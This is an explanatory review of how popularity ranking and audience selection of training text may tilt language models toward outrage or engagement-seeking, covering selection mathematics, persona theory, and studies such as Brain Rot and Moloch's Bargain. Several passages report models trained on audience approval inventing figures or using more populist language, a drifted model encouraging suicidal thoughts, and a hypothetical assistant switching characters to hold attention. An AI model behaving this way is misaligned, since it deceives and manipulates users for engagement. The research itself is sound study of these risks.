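The gain is larger when texts differ more in popularity, and it is zero when they are all equally popular.

A related proof covers a filter that keeps some texts and drops the rest. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) starts from the chance that a model's own output would pass the filter. This chance equals an average over the original texts, in which texts that fail count as zero and each text that passes counts as u, the new model's probability for it divided by the old model's. Since u is always at least 1 + log u, replacing u with 1 + log u gives a lower bound. Training can change only one part of this bound, the average log-probability of the texts that passed, which is what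 a model maximises when it learns to predict them. Better prediction of the kept texts therefore raises the lower bound on the model's chance of passing. The guarantee is weak because the bound may be far below the actual chance.

### A worked example

Suppose 20% of posts are outraged, and outraged posts have twice the weight e^r of calm ones. In a pool of 100 posts, the 20 outraged ones count as 40 and the 80 calm ones count as 80. For large K, outraged posts make up 40/120 of the selection, or 33%.

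If people choose between only two posts at a time, both posts are outraged in 4% of pairs, and exactly one is outraged in 32%. People choose the outraged post in two thirds of these mixed pairs, so outraged posts make up 4% + 21.3%, or about 25%, of the posts they choose.

The β = 1 penalty leads to the same 33%. If r is 0 for calm posts and log 2 (about 0.69) for outraged ones, a model that stays at 20% outrage gets J = 0.14, and one that moves to 33% gets 0.18. A model that writes only outrage gets the highest reward, but the penalty lowers its J to −0.92.

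The table shows the results of repeating the selection three times. In the last column, only a tenth of each new corpus is selected, with a large K, from the latest model's output. The other nine tenths is fresh text with the original 20% share of outrage.

| Outraged share | Large K | K = 2 | Large K, a tenth of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| After one round | 33.3% | 25.3% | 21.3% |
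| After two rounds | 50.0% | 31.6% | 21.5% |
| After three rounds | 66.7% | 38.8% | 21.5% |

The last column hardly changes after the first round, and more rounds would not take it past about 21.5%. If half of each corpus were selected, the share would level off at 37%. The amount of unselected text therefore matters more than the number of rounds.

The doubling is an assumption. Even if it is right for some platform, the last column describes open corpora better than the first does, because these corpora contain little Reddit text and their web filters probably don't favour outrage.

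### Where would further rounds come from?

Selecting popular posts every year doesn't by itself produce the growth in the first two columns. If 20% of the new posts people write each year are outraged, a developer who selects the popular ones gets 33% outraged posts each year.

The tilt compounds only if the new pool already reflects the earlier selection. That can happen if people post a model's output, other people vote on it or share it, and developers train the next model on the most popular posts. It could also happen if human writers copy what was popular.

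Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that models already learn from earlier models' outputs that users have selected. GPT-3.5's training data, for example, included web text from after GPT-3's release, and some of it was GPT-3 output that users had thought worth sharing. Corrêa and colleagues call this reinforcement learning with an implicit reward. They prove that training only on accepted outputs pushes a model in the same direction as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with a reward of 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for rejected ones.

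They also tested how much the loop can change a model. A small model, Qwen3 4B, tried to solve 1,000 problems in each of three planning games, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. A program kept the correct solutions, and the next generation of the model trained on them along with those from earlier generations. After five generations, the model solved about three times as many problems in two of the games and five times as many in the third. It also found longer plans than the original model did.

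No generation received an explicit reward, so selection followed by imitation can improve whatever is being selected for. But this was close to a best case, because every training example had passed a check that was always right. On the web, selected model output is mixed with a great deal of other text, and people share things for inconsistent reasons. This inconsistency also worries Corrêa and colleagues because the reward implied by what people share, which nobody designs or inspects, could work against a developer's safety training.

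Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on ten kinds of picture, then retrained it ten times on 2,500 images selected from 50,000 it had generated. When the selection favoured images that a classifier recognised as aeroplanes, the model came to produce only aeroplanes. In another test, the selection favoured any image the classifier was confident about. Some kinds of picture still displaced others, because the classifier was more confident about them. Engagement formulas could promote outrage in the same indirect way, even though they have no term for anger. When selected images made up only a third of the training data, the mix of pictures stayed roughly even, although the score used for selection still rose.

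### Readers who disagree

The first two columns of the table also assume that everyone shares one taste. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, let two groups take turns at random. One group makes a fraction q of the choices using reward r₁, and the other makes the rest using r₂. For large K, each round multiplies the probability of a text by

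q × e^r₁(x)/Z₁ + (1 − q) × e^r₂(x)/Z₂

Under certain conditions, a model provably settles on a mixture of two groups' favourites instead of collapsing onto one group's, even if it trains only on selected output. The groups must like clearly different things, and neither can be too small. If their tastes are far enough apart, the share of each group's favourites in the mixture approaches that group's share of the choices.

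The conditions matter a lot when preferences are mild. Suppose one group gives outraged posts double weight and the other gives calm posts double weight. By the formula, the outraged share of posts settles at 3q − 1, where q is the fraction of choices made by the group that prefers outrage. If that group makes half of the choices, half of the posts end up outraged. If it makes 40% of the choices, the outraged share is 20%, the same as at the start of the example. If it makes a third or less, outraged posts disappear. With tenfold instead of double weights, the outraged share settles at about 26% when the group makes 30% of the choices.

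Experiments with the same ten kinds of picture show a similar threshold. Falahati and colleagues measured variety by entropy, which is 0 if every picture is of the same kind and 2.3 if all ten kinds are equally common. Entropy was 0.03 after retraining with a single preference, 1.10 with two equally influential preferences, and 1.69 with five. But when one of two preferences determined only 30% of the choices, entropy was 0.04, barely higher than with a single preference.

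This is somewhat reassuring for large, mixed audiences, but people on a partisan forum may have nearly the same taste. The result also depends on the groups taking turns. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, models a case where every text has to get past both a developer and the public. If there are texts that both like best, only those survive. Web corpora resemble this case, since a popular post still has to pass the developer's filters. If users vote for outrage and the developer filters out insults, the combination would favour outrage without insults.

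Audiences' tastes can also change. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that people gradually come to like what the model shows them. If the model trains only on selected output, whichever kind of text has a big enough head start takes over and people's tastes shift to match, so the final result is poor evidence of what they originally wanted. Mixing in enough fixed outside data leads to the same stable outcome from any starting point. This again makes fresh human text the main protection, as long as people haven't started writing like the model.

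### Does the tilt stay in feed-like text?

All these results describe a model's output as a whole, so they don't show which prompts produce the extra outrage. A prompt usually contains clues about the kind of text it comes from, and a model can use them.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, illustrate this with a corpus made of Wikipedia and Reddit. A model trained on it has to work out which source it is continuing:

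P(next token | context) = Σ P(next token | context, source) × P(source | context)

The sum runs over the two sources. A few sentences that sound like Reddit can raise Reddit's probability enough that the model continues in that style.

The same formula shows how context could mostly confine a tilt to prompts that resemble feed posts. In an imaginary corpus of feed posts and gardening guides, 20% of the feed posts and none of the guides are outraged. Selection then raises the outraged share of the feed posts to 33%. For a prompt that is 90% likely to be the start of a feed post, the chance of an outraged continuation rises from 18% to 30%. For a question about compost that has only a 1% chance of coming from a feed, it rises from 0.2% to 0.33%. Both chances rise by the same proportion, but the increase for the compost question is too small for a gardener to notice.

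Real models do connect style with source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) compares two models with 1.6 billion parameters, both trained on DCLM-Baseline, the corpus filtered with the help of popular Reddit explanations. For most of its training, one model got each page's web address before the text, while the other was trained without these added addresses. Both models then wrote 4,096 short texts, with and without Wikipedia's address in front. The address made the output of both models less toxic. The model trained without added addresses must have learned what usually follows such an address from mentions of it in the text.

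The effect was much stronger in the model trained with web addresses. On knowledge and reasoning tests, invented addresses, such as one for a quiz site, made almost no difference to the ordinary model's performance. Ordinary pretraining therefore gives a model some ability to distinguish between sources, but developers can't assume that ability is reliable.

Some ways of preparing a corpus probably make it harder for a model to confine a ranker's bias to Reddit-like text. For Dolma, Ai2 split Reddit threads into separate comments, which removed the post each comment was responding to. If a comment turns angry halfway through, the text before that point may not show that it comes from an argument on Reddit, so the model learns to predict slightly more anger after ordinary sentences. Even a bias confined to Reddit-like text could affect many chatbot answers, because a stranger's question followed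 by a long answer is a common pattern on Reddit.

### Imitating the result or pursuing the goal?

If a tilt toward outrage does spread to ordinary prompts, the model would tend to write outraged text. To show that it had also absorbed the ranker's objective, one would need evidence that it wrote this way in order to increase engagement.

A corpus alone can't show whether a model trained on it has absorbed a ranker's objective. A corpus with 33% outraged posts could come from people who write 20% outraged posts, with selection raising the share, or from people who write 33%, with developers collecting everything. If the posts are otherwise alike, the two corpora are the same, and so are the models trained on them, even though an implicit objective shaped only the first corpus. Telling the two cases apart requires a second model or corpus for comparison.

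The match with RLHF is weaker support for a learned objective than it first seems. Korbak and colleagues argue that RLHF with a KL penalty is better understood as Bayesian inference than as reward-seeking. They treat the original model as a prior belief about what text looks like and e^(r/β) as evidence about which texts are good. Combining the two by Bayes' rule gives the tilted distribution. On this view, even a model trained directly on rewards is still a model of text, with different probabilities. If so, the fact that selection leads to the same distribution is no reason to think that the model has learned an objective.

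They call this account preliminary, and it describes only the ideal end point of training. Two models could write equally well on the prompts they trained on and behave differently on others. RLHF and imitation also use different information. In RLHF, the model generates its own answers and training pushes it away from the bad ones. A model trained on selected text never sees the rejected text, so it has less to learn from about what separates the two.

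Other researchers argue that any model trained to predict the next token contains a reward function, which can be calculated from the probabilities the model assigns. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes their proofs, which treat the training text as the work of near-perfect experts and find the reward that would explain why those experts wrote it.

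That assumption fits a collection of good mathematical solutions better than it fits the web, where most posts get little attention and many writers weren't seeking it. The result is also too general to identify an engagement objective. A model trained on unselected text also contains a reward function in this sense, which assigns high values to whatever people usually write. If ranking made outraged posts more common, their value would rise, but so would the value of any phrase that became common for unrelated reasons.

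X's changes to its ranking formula suggest a practical way to tell whether a model is imitating a style or pursuing engagement. A model that had picked up the style of 2023, when replies had a very large weight, would keep ending its posts with provocative questions. A model pursuing engagement would stop once it had information about a rule that gives no credit for replies to those questions, as X's current rule may.

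The test is less clear for a very good imitator. Someone who posts for a living would read about the rule and change tactics. The output of a model that accurately predicts what this person would write next has to change in the same way, although the model is still only predicting.

### Writers who aim for engagement

Selection can change how often texts appear, but it can't add a text that the first model had no chance of writing. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if a model keeps training on selected output alone, it ends up producing only the most popular texts that the first model could write, in their original relative proportions.

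Writers, by contrast, can create new kinds of posts. When Facebook changed its algorithm in 2018, a political party could write kinds of attack it had never tried before. Writers can also change what goes into each post. In the game devised by Immorlica and colleagues, they increase tricks and quality together, a combination that no reweighting of plain posts would produce. Exponential tilting is therefore a poor model of how writers adapt and may understate how far their adaptation can move the text.

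Selection and adaptation could also teach a model different things. Selection can fill a corpus with posts by people who were simply angry. Adaptation adds posts by people who were trying to get a reaction, and predicting these well may require some understanding of what those people wanted. Advice columns on how to go viral spell out the strategy. If a model learns engagement-seeking from pretraining, it seems more likely to learn it from these posts and columns than from a popularity filter. It would still be learning how certain people behave, and might use that knowledge only when writing as one of them.

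### Which character answers?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to predict text by many people by simulating many characters, or personas, with their own goals and styles. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character that users talk to. A model could therefore be excellent at writing as an engagement-seeking influencer without its Assistant resembling one.

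But according to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers in the corpus, so it inherits whatever values those fragments contain. If the helpful explainers in a corpus also tend to exaggerate to hold their readers' attention, an assistant based on them might do the same. This seems a more realistic worry than ranting, which developers would notice and train away.

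Marks and colleagues add that context determines what a model learns about a character. Fine-tuning a model to insert security flaws into code that users wanted for ordinary purposes can make it broadly malicious. The same code doesn't have this effect if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because the model is then following instructions. By the same reasoning, an outraged answer to a question about compost would suggest a generally angry character, but an outraged reply in a furious thread is weak evidence about how its author behaves elsewhere. Most outrage in ranked feeds is presumably about subjects that make people angry, which should limit how far a model generalizes from it. Their evidence comes mainly from fine-tuning, though, and pretraining on a mixed corpus may work differently.

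Post-training doesn't remove the other characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed the internal directions that correspond to four character traits in Olmo 3. The directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still be used to steer the finished model, though post-training had changed how strongly the traits showed. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models can drift away from the assistant character during a conversation. In one case, a model that had drifted encouraged suicidal thoughts. A feed-like character might likewise come back in a long, heated exchange.

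Post-training could undo some of the protection that context gives. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) points out that a pretrained model adapts its personality to the text before it, whereas post-training aims for one consistent voice. That consistency usually helps, since the assistant stays calm even if the user is not. But if the chosen voice is slightly dramatic, the drama will appear in answers to questions about compost as well as in political arguments.

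Some evidence suggests that an assistant's tendencies can spread beyond its own answers. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a harmless probability problem (heads) and planning to poison a city's water (tails). When asked to continue the message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it leaned towards the task it preferred, while its pretrained version typically treated the coin as fair.

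*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) looked for the same bias at each stage of Olmo 3's post-training. In the version trained to answer directly, the bias appeared during direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The version trained to reason at length never developed it. So the bias doesn't always spread, and where it did, the spread began in post-training, not pretraining. If a developer used votes to decide which answers were better, the votes would enter training at a stage like this.

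Marks and colleagues also describe how a model could acquire something closer to a real engagement objective. If a developer post-trains an assistant to keep users engaged, the model might learn a simple mechanism that predicts which character would hold a given user's attention and switches to it. Each character could be sincere, and none would need to care about engagement, but the system as a whole would pursue it. The example is hypothetical, and it involves training on users' reactions. Learning to predict popular posts doesn't put the same direct pressure on a model to switch characters for each reader.

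## What happened when models were trained on popular posts or audience votes?

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on short, popular tweets reasoned less well than models trained on long tweets nobody had reacted to. The popular tweets were also angrier. But the experiment mostly measured reasoning, memory and safety, and its design can't show whether a ranking algorithm made any difference. When other researchers rewarded models directly for winning over an audience, the models often, but not always, became less truthful.

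### How the Brain Rot experiment worked

Xing and colleagues started with a million public tweets from 2021 to 2023. They measured each tweet's popularity by adding up its likes, retweets, replies and quotes. They then built two training sets of 1.22 million tokens each from the extremes of this collection.

| | Popular set ("junk") | Comparison set |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Under 30 tokens (about half of all tweets) | Over 100 tokens (the longest 1%) |
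| Popularity | Over 500 (the top 3%) | 0 (about 43% of all tweets) |

The researchers call the popular set "junk" because they think short, popular posts hold people's attention in a trivial way. Nobody read these tweets to judge their quality.

The researchers started with four models that already worked as assistants: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B. Each went through continual pretraining, with three passes over the tweets, and then brief instruction tuning on 5,000 examples.

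The instruction tuning matters because training an assistant to predict tweets makes it worse at following instructions. Without the tuning, Llama scored 51 points lower on a test of long texts after training on the popular tweets than after training on the comparison tweets. With it, the gap shrank to 19 points, which suggests that much of the initial damage was to the model's ability to follow instructions.

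ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, which the models answered after being told to think step by step. RULER tests whether a model can find or combine facts hidden in long artificial texts. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests, and GPT-4o rates how harmful the replies are, so a higher score is worse.

### More popular tweets, lower scores

Xing and colleagues also mixed the two sets in different proportions. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

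| Share of popular tweets | ARC-Challenge | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on tweets | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Llama's steady fall on ARC-Challenge is good evidence that something about the popular set harms reasoning, since all five mixtures would be unlikely to line up in order by chance. Its ARC-Challenge score fell 14.9 points between 0% and 100% popular tweets, compared with 6.7 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B, 4.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 3.9 for Qwen3 4B.

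The 20% row is the most relevant to ordinary training data. Llama did about as well with 20% popular tweets as with none, even though 20% is seven times their share of the original collection. The other 80% were unusually long tweets, so this mixture is not a natural sample either. Still, the result gives no sign that a small share of viral posts does much harm to a model of this size.

The size of the effect also depends on the learning rate, which controls how strongly each training step changes the model. With a tenth of the usual rate, the RULER gap between models trained on the two sets was 4.3 points instead of 18.7. With ten times the usual rate, the gap was 28.7 points, and even the model trained on the comparison tweets scored only 40.3.

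Xing and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Llama 3 70B. After training on popular tweets, its score on ARC-Challenge (without step-by-step thinking) fell from 57.8 to 52.7. They don't report a result for a 70B model trained on the comparison tweets, so some of that drop may come from training on tweets of any kind.

### Popularity or length?

The popular tweets were also much shorter than the comparison tweets. To separate the effects of length and popularity, Xing and colleagues built one pair of sets that differed only in the length rule and another that differed only in the popularity rule. The table shows how much worse Llama did after training on the junk set in each pair.

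| Rule separating the two sets | ARC-Challenge | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
| Popularity only | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |
| Both | −14.9 | −18.7 | +20.8 |

Popularity had a larger effect than length on ARC-Challenge, which tests reasoning, but length had the larger effect on the other two tests. On AdvBench, which tests safety, the effect of length was more than four times that of popularity. Xing and colleagues' summary that popularity is a better indicator of brain rot than length therefore holds for reasoning but not for safety.

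Using both rules damaged reasoning less than using popularity alone, which suggests that differences of a few points may be noise.

Training on popular tweets seems to have changed the kinds of mistakes the models made. GPT-4o-mini sorted Llama's wrong answers on ARC-Challenge by type of mistake. After training on short tweets of any popularity, Llama got 402 questions wrong and gave no reasoning for 30% of them. After training on short, popular tweets, it got 501 wrong and gave no reasoning for 75%.

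Answering immediately is a very different habit from expressing outrage. It's not clear why popular tweets would encourage immediate answers more than other short tweets do. One untested possibility is that a popular short tweet is usually a complete statement, such as a joke or a verdict, whereas many unpopular ones are replies in the middle of a conversation.

### Sensational tweets did less damage

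Xing and colleagues also defined junk by content, using GPT-4o-mini to sort tweets into "junk" and "high-quality". The model classed a tweet as junk if it contained, for example, a conspiracy theory, an exaggerated claim, clickbait wording or boasts about a perfect life. Its labels matched those of three human annotators 76% of the time.

This definition is much closer to sensationalism than popularity is, yet the sensational tweets did less damage than the popular ones. Llama scored 67.7 on ARC-Challenge after training on the sensational tweets and 76.6 after training on the high-quality tweets. Mixing in 20% high-quality tweets closed this 8.9-point gap. On AdvBench, the two kinds of tweets gave almost the same result (84.4 and 83.8), and both were far worse than no training on tweets.

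Sensational tweets don't fully explain the harm from training on popular ones. Popularity was only weakly related to GPT-4o-mini's judgement of quality, and filtering out every exaggerated tweet would still leave many short, popular ones.

### What ordinary tweets do to a model

The comparison set was an odd choice for finding out what popularity adds. Plain English has roughly four characters per token, so a tweet at the usual 280-character limit has about 70 tokens. Tweets with over 100 tokens probably contain strings of links, hashtags or usernames, or come from paying users, who got a higher limit in 2023.

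About 14% of the comparison tweets were exact duplicates, compared with 5% of the popular ones, and the comparison tweets used "I" and similar words only a quarter as often. These figures also suggest that many of the comparison tweets may have been advertisements or automatic announcements. If so, the experiment partly compares personal tweets with advertisements and announcements.

Two further training sets, a random sample of tweets and text from the web corpus C4, help with this problem. Both had the same number of tokens as the original sets.

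| What Llama 3 8B trained on | ARC-Challenge | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Web pages (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Long, ignored tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |

Only about 3% of tweets in the collection had a popularity above 500, so a random sample contains few of them. Yet training on random tweets produced about 70% of the gap between the two original sets on both RULER and AdvBench. Most of the harm to long-text skills and safety therefore comes from training on tweets in general.

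For reasoning, however, random tweets produced only about a third of the gap on ARC-Challenge, and the model trained on popular tweets scored almost 10 points lower than the one trained on random tweets. Some of that difference will be due to length, because about half of random tweets have more than 30 tokens. But together with the ablation, it is fairly good evidence that popular tweets are worse for reasoning than typical tweets.

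Web pages also lowered the ARC-Challenge score, by about as much as random tweets did. Training an assistant on a small amount of almost any raw text seems to hurt its performance, so comparing a trained model only with the original would make the popular tweets seem responsible for the whole drop.

### Were the popular tweets angrier?

The popular tweets were angrier and more negative than the comparison tweets, although most of them weren't angry. Xing and colleagues ran automatic classifiers on 5,000 tweets from each set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average anger score was 0.016 for the popular tweets and 0.003 for the comparison tweets. The average negative sentiment score was 0.175 for the popular tweets and 0.058 for the comparison tweets. These differences were 0.24 standard deviations for anger and 0.55 for negative sentiment. The popular tweets also scored higher for toxicity and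 insults.

Milli and colleagues found something similar when they compared two feeds for the same person, but Xing and colleagues compared very popular short tweets with ignored long ones. If the ignored set is full of announcements, almost any collection of tweets written by people would look angry by comparison.

The sensational tweets were also angrier than the high-quality tweets. But they were less negative on average, because the high-quality set included long, critical commentary about politics. A developer who removed negative tweets to avoid outrage would also lose some of the more thoughtful writing.

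### Did the models' personalities change?

If training on popular posts gives a model a hostile disposition, the change should appear on prompts that have nothing to do with Twitter. Xing and colleagues looked for this with TRAIT, a multiple-choice test that describes everyday situations and asks the model what to do. Its score for psychopathy is the one that attracted the most striking result:

| Psychopathy score | No tweets | Long, ignored tweets | Short, popular tweets |
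|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

Llama's score was nearly twice as high after training on popular tweets as after training on ignored ones. But training on the ignored tweets, which were long and had no likes, shares or replies, also raised its score by more than 37 points. Qwen2.5 7B's scores after the two kinds of training differed by less than one point. Qwen3 4B scored far lower after training on the popular tweets than before training on either set.

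Llama's score was also unstable. As the share of popular tweets rose from 0% to 100%, the score went from 39.7 to 39.3, 29.4, 74.1 and 75.7. With sensational tweets, it was 25.8 at 0%, 9.3 at 80% and 46.1 at 100%. This instability makes the score weak evidence about the effect of any one kind of tweet.

Agreeableness changed less dramatically but more consistently. In all four models, it was lower after training on popular tweets than after training on ignored ones, by 11.0 points in Llama and between 2.3 and 2.7 in the others. Xing and colleagues suggest that the popular tweets' anger and frequent use of "I" may explain the models' higher scores for narcissism and related traits. But sensational tweets were also angrier and more self-referential, and after training on those, narcissism fell and agreeableness rose.

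A model that chooses the callous option in a test also does not necessarily write callously. None of the tests asked a model to write a headline or an opinion piece, which would have shown more directly whether it had learned to favor outrage.

### Why this is not a test of ranking

Popularity is a poor proxy for the effect of a ranking algorithm. Xing and colleagues' measure of popularity leaves out views, so it can't separate a tweet's appeal from its reach. They acknowledge that a badly written post can become popular because its author is influential. For example, a footballer's two-word tweet would count as popular even if every user had a chronological feed.

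The length rule was added partly to select tweets that were popular for their content, but short tweets by famous people pass it easily. The subject of the tweets is also uncontrolled. If football and pop music are more popular than planning law, models trained on the two sets will learn about different subjects as well as learning different styles.

The data don't record which feed showed a tweet to whom, so researchers can't use them to work out how popular each tweet would have been without ranking. The experiment tests an extreme version of the selection route, in which a developer trains a model only on posts that hundreds of people reacted to. The result would be just as true of a platform without a ranker.

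The first version of the study, submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference as *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, describes a comparison set of long tweets with a popularity of up to 500. Llama scored 74.9 on ARC-Challenge after training on that set, and 72.1 in the revised study, where the comparison tweets had no reactions. If popularity steadily harmed reasoning, excluding tweets with any reactions should have raised the score. The lower score is only weak evidence against that, because most tweets get few reactions, so the two comparison sets may have been similar and the difference may be chance.

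The revised version also makes more cautious claims. The first version called data quality "a causal driver" of declining ability, while the revision says that social effects "could be" one and limits its findings to Twitter.

### Could more training undo the damage?

Further training undid some of the damage to the Llama model that had trained only on popular tweets. Xing and colleagues gave it up to ten times as much instruction tuning and, in separate tests, continued its pretraining on web pages or on long tweets that got little engagement. Instruction tuning helped more than either kind of continued pretraining.

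Even with all 50,000 instruction examples, the model remained 17.3 points worse than the original on ARC-Challenge (compared with about 20 in the main results), 9 points worse on RULER (compared with about 23) and 17.4 points worse on AdvBench (compared with about 27). The model therefore recovered much of its ability to handle long texts, but little of its reasoning.

Xing and colleagues conclude that the effect is deeply internalised, but the choice of repair material could also explain why it persisted. The 50,000 repair examples contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the tweets, or about 117 tokens each, including the question. Answers that short leave little room for the step-by-step reasoning that the model had stopped doing. A few thousand long, worked solutions might have been more effective.

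Some evidence suggests that the model could still reason with help. When GPT-4o-mini criticised the model's answers, the model gradually skipped fewer steps, and after six rounds it skipped them about as rarely as the original model did. But GPT-4o-mini also corrected facts and logic, so this improvement doesn't show that the original ability had survived intact. When the model had to criticise its own answers, it made more mistakes.

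The untouched Llama is also a demanding standard. The model trained on long, ignored tweets scored 5 points below it on ARC-Challenge, so even removing all the effects of popularity would have left a gap.

### Later studies of social media text

Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models*, reused the Brain Rot data to test a method for choosing training text. The method uses signals from a model's final layer to estimate how each candidate text would change the model, in order to select texts that would change it in a desired way. A model trained on the selected tweets was about four times as accurate as baseline models on one part of RULER, where the task is to identify the most common words in a long list. This supports the idea that the choice of tweets matters, but it isn't an independent replication of the original finding because the aim was to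 test the selection method.

In *The Moltbook Files* (2026), Brach, Beltoft and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B on 232,000 posts from Moltbook, a site like Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote. They then tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Accuracy fell from 36.6% to 18.7% after the heaviest training, but this result can easily mislead without a comparison.

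The harm from training on Moltbook may not be specific to text written by AI. Training the same model on an equally large sample from Reddit also lowered its accuracy, to 21.4%. With the lightest training, Reddit did slightly more harm than Moltbook.

Neither sample was chosen for popularity, and anger was the strongest emotion in only 63 Moltbook posts (0.03%). A model can therefore become much less truthful after training on social media posts that were not chosen for popularity and are rarely angry. If a model gets worse after training on viral posts, that alone does not show that virality was the cause, so the random tweets in the Brain Rot study are a useful comparison.

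### Letting an audience choose the training examples

Some researchers skip the web corpus and train a model directly on an audience's choices. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou did this for social media posts, election speeches and sales pitches. The title refers to an essay about competition that leaves everyone worse off. For social media, the method has three steps:

1. The model reads a news article and writes two posts about it. The prompt asks for a post that will get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".
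2. GPT-4o-mini plays 20 characters, each of whom sees the two posts and picks one to like.
3. The model learns to imitate the post that most of the characters picked, including the reasoning it wrote before the post. The losing post is thrown away.

El and Zou call this method rejection fine-tuning. It is the same kind of selection followed by imitation that can, in theory, match training on a reward. They also tested text feedback, which additionally trains the model to predict the characters' comments on both posts.

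They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 articles and tested them on another 1,024. After training, Qwen's posts beat those of the original model in 55.4% of contests with rejection fine-tuning and 57.5% with text feedback. Llama's won 52.8% and 52.4%. GPT-4o then checked the models' writing for several problems. Each cell gives the share of texts with the problem before training, after rejection fine-tuning and after text feedback:

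| Problem | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% → 3.97% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 6.64% → 5.53% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% → 1.69% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.24% → 1.37% |
| Disinformation in speeches | 5.70% → 6.97% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% → 6.41% |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69% → 30.01% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.45% → 24.97% |
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.43% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.41% → 2.60% |

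El and Zou report a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's posts, which is a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell by more than a quarter, even though the audience liked them more than before.

"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o checked only for numbers and quantitative claims that weren't in the article. In one example, the article said that a bombing had killed at least 78 people and the post said 80. A post that blamed the wrong group for the bombing would have passed the check if it contained no new numbers.

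El and Zou found that populist language, such as "fight for the people" or "the system is broken", increased in the speeches for both models and both training methods. This is their closest result to a measure of anger or outrage, which they didn't measure in the posts. The increase fits the evidence that ranked feeds favour posts that set one group against another.

### How far can these results be trusted?

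The audience consisted of 20 artificial characters from a dataset that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. They saw the posts but not the article, so they could not tell when a number was invented. El and Zou point out that real users have outside knowledge and might punish false claims.

When El and Zou replaced the characters with simple demographic profiles that gave only details such as age and income, the results for social media became less clear. Disinformation in Qwen's posts fell slightly with rejection fine-tuning (from 2.70% to 2.38%) but rose to 4.79% with text feedback. It fell with both methods in Llama's posts. Posts encouraging unsafe acts became rarer in three of the four cases. The most dependable finding was the increase in populist language in speeches, which again occurred every time and ranged from 14% to 25%.

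With text feedback, Qwen started with a lower rate of disinformation than Llama for both audiences, but all four trained models ended up with disinformation in about 5% of posts. This could be a coincidence, or training may have moved both models towards a common style, perhaps that of GPT-4o-mini, whose comments they were learning to predict. If so, the audience wasn't rewarding made-up claims as such.

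Selection alone also can't fully explain Qwen's increase. One round of choosing between two posts can at most double the share of any kind of post, so it could raise Qwen's share of posts with invented numbers from 1.66% to only about 3.3%, but rejection fine-tuning raised it to 3.97%. The excess is only about seven posts, which could be chance, but selection would reach even 3.3% only if every post with an invented number beat every post without one.

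Perhaps the fine-tuning itself made Qwen slightly less accurate with numbers, regardless of what the audience preferred. Training a model on randomly chosen posts would test this, but El and Zou compared their trained models only with the originals. They averaged three runs of GPT-4o's checks, which reduces errors in the checking but doesn't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

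El and Zou tested one trained model on people. Participants chose between sales pitches written by Llama before and after training with text feedback, and preferred those written after training in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in simulation. The statistical test treats the 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 people judging 49 products, so the result is less certain than it appears. The comparison also shows only that people found the pitches more persuasive. El and Zou didn't test the social media posts on people.

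### Rewarding a model for changing minds

Reinforcement learning can apply much more pressure than a single round of selection. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used it to train models to persuade a simulated juror. The cases came from records of trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The model played the prosecutor and had three messages to argue for conviction, using a fixed list of evidence. After each message, another language model playing the juror stated how likely it was to convict.

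The reward was essentially

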